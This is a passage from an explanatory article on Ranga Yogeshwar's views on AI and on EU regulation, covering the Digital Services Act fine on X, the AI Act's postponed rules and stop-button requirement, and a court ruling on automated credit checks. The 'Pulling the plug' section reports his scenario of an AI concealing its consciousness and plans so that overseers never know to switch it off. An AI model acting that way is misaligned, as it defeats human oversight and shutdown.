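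His argument about enforcement is stronger. The European Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and took two years to impose the first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million, for misleading blue ticks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. American officials denounced the fine as an attack on free speech. Later that month the US government barred five people from entering the country, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and the two heads of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse. Yogeshwar had expected companies to complain of censorship, but by then the US government was doing so as well.

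EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities responsible for the AI Act and set penalties. Germany missed the deadline because its coalition government had collapsed in late 2024, according to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. A ministry draft of September 2025 would make the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates the telephone and electricity networks, the central authority. The federal cabinet approved a bill in February 2026.

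In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Some of the pressure had come from within Europe, where Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and dozens of other companies had asked for a two-year pause that summer, so fear of American technology companies can't be the only explanation. Yogeshwar had asked for a clear law, but critics consider parts of this one ambiguous and a bad fit for language models, as the Science Media Center notes.

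By late 2024 Yogeshwar sounded more hopeful. He credited the EU with laying down basic principles in the AI Act, and he told NIM Insights that the time of the monopolists was coming to an end, mentioning that Google might be broken up. He imagined a paid assistant that would give neutral advice on purchases such as washing machines, and said he would "fire" it if a friend had bought a better and cheaper one. But in September 2025 an American judge declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Yogeshwar had also said in the NIM Insights interview that only the giants could afford to train large models, so it is hard to see which new companies would build his neutral assistant.

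### Using what nobody understands

In his talks, Yogeshwar has asked audiences whether they would use an AI that is not transparent and that they do not understand. He told DW Akademie that a majority says yes. He gave no numbers, and people who attend talks about technology are hardly typical of the population.

They may also have been right. A good record can justify trust in software, such as a program that looks for tumours, even if nobody can trace its decisions. Yogeshwar's own advice to NIM Insights was "Try it!", because only trying shows where AI works well and where it doesn't. He gave the example of photographing a broken heating pump and asking an AI what is wrong. If the answer gets the pump running, the owner has little reason to care how the AI reached it.

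A person rejected by a computer can't test anything in this way, and on this point European law has moved in the direction Yogeshwar wanted. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used the personal data. Saying how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a formula would not.

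### Pulling the plug

In the NIM Insights interview, Yogeshwar called human control of AI one of the central demands of regulation, but conceded that it must seem "almost illusory" given how well these systems perform. He said people must still be able to shut them down in the worst case. In the most extreme scenario, he said, AI might one day relate to humans as humans do to farm animals. He argued that such ideas should be taken seriously because today's AI can influence the development of tomorrow's, and because an AI might develop an agenda of its own.

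The AI Act contains a rule very like his plug. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The Commission proposed to postpone this rule, among others.

An off switch only helps if somebody knows when to use it, and Yogeshwar himself gave a reason they might not. He said that if he were a particularly clever AI, he would hide his consciousness for as long as possible so that people would go on "feeding" him. An AI that could do that could also hide its plans, and then nobody would know to switch it off. But an AI doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. A chess program pursues a win without, as far as anyone can tell, experiencing anything, and a more capable system could pursue a harmful goal in the same way.

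The subject reached a large German audience on 20 October 2026, when the ZDF talk show "Markus Lanz" debated whether AI was already superintelligent. *Ist KI schon superintelligent?* in the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger announces a dispute about the risks between a researcher, an ethicist and a digital expert. It names the researcher, Hans Uszkoreit, but does not mention Yogeshwar. No statement by Yogeshwar on loss of control is known from that autumn.

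### Learning, and the talks of 2025 and 2026

Yogeshwar also seems to have made no documented statement on schools since 2023. He came closest in the NIM Insights interview, which followed a lecture named after his grandson Emil, born in 2020. He said Emil's generation will find AI as normal as smartphones are today. He complained that many people who talk about AI dismiss it without knowing anything about it, and advised them to experiment "with open eyes and without fear" and then think about what they had seen. This is sensible advice for adults who can judge the results, but a pupil who asks a chatbot about the Thirty Years' War often can't. He did not say what a teacher should do about that.

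In the same conversation, Yogeshwar said his "real wake-up call" was "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He said the machine had written the paper's abstract, which is almost certainly wrong. The researchers had trained their models to translate sentences and analyse grammar, and models trained for those tasks would not have produced a summary of the research.

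The record for 2025 and 2026 contains little more than titles and announcements. London Speaker Bureau's *Ranga Yogeshwar*, a promotional sheet in circulation by April 2025, calls him an AI thought leader and offers a talk titled "ChatGPT – Was kann KI?" ("What can AI do?"). DAI Heidelberg's *Ranga Yogeshwar*, an undated notice for a lecture at Heidelberg University, says he regards AI as an epochal, evolutionary leap. It lists this leap alongside climate change and species loss, and says he will ask what new priorities and values the world needs.

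His latest known appearance was in September 2026 at the DigitalXchange conference, held at the technical university in Gummersbach, east of Cologne. In a one-sentence summary in *„DigitalXchange“-Konferenz*, Weitzdoerfer writes that Yogeshwar explained why people cannot avoid AI.
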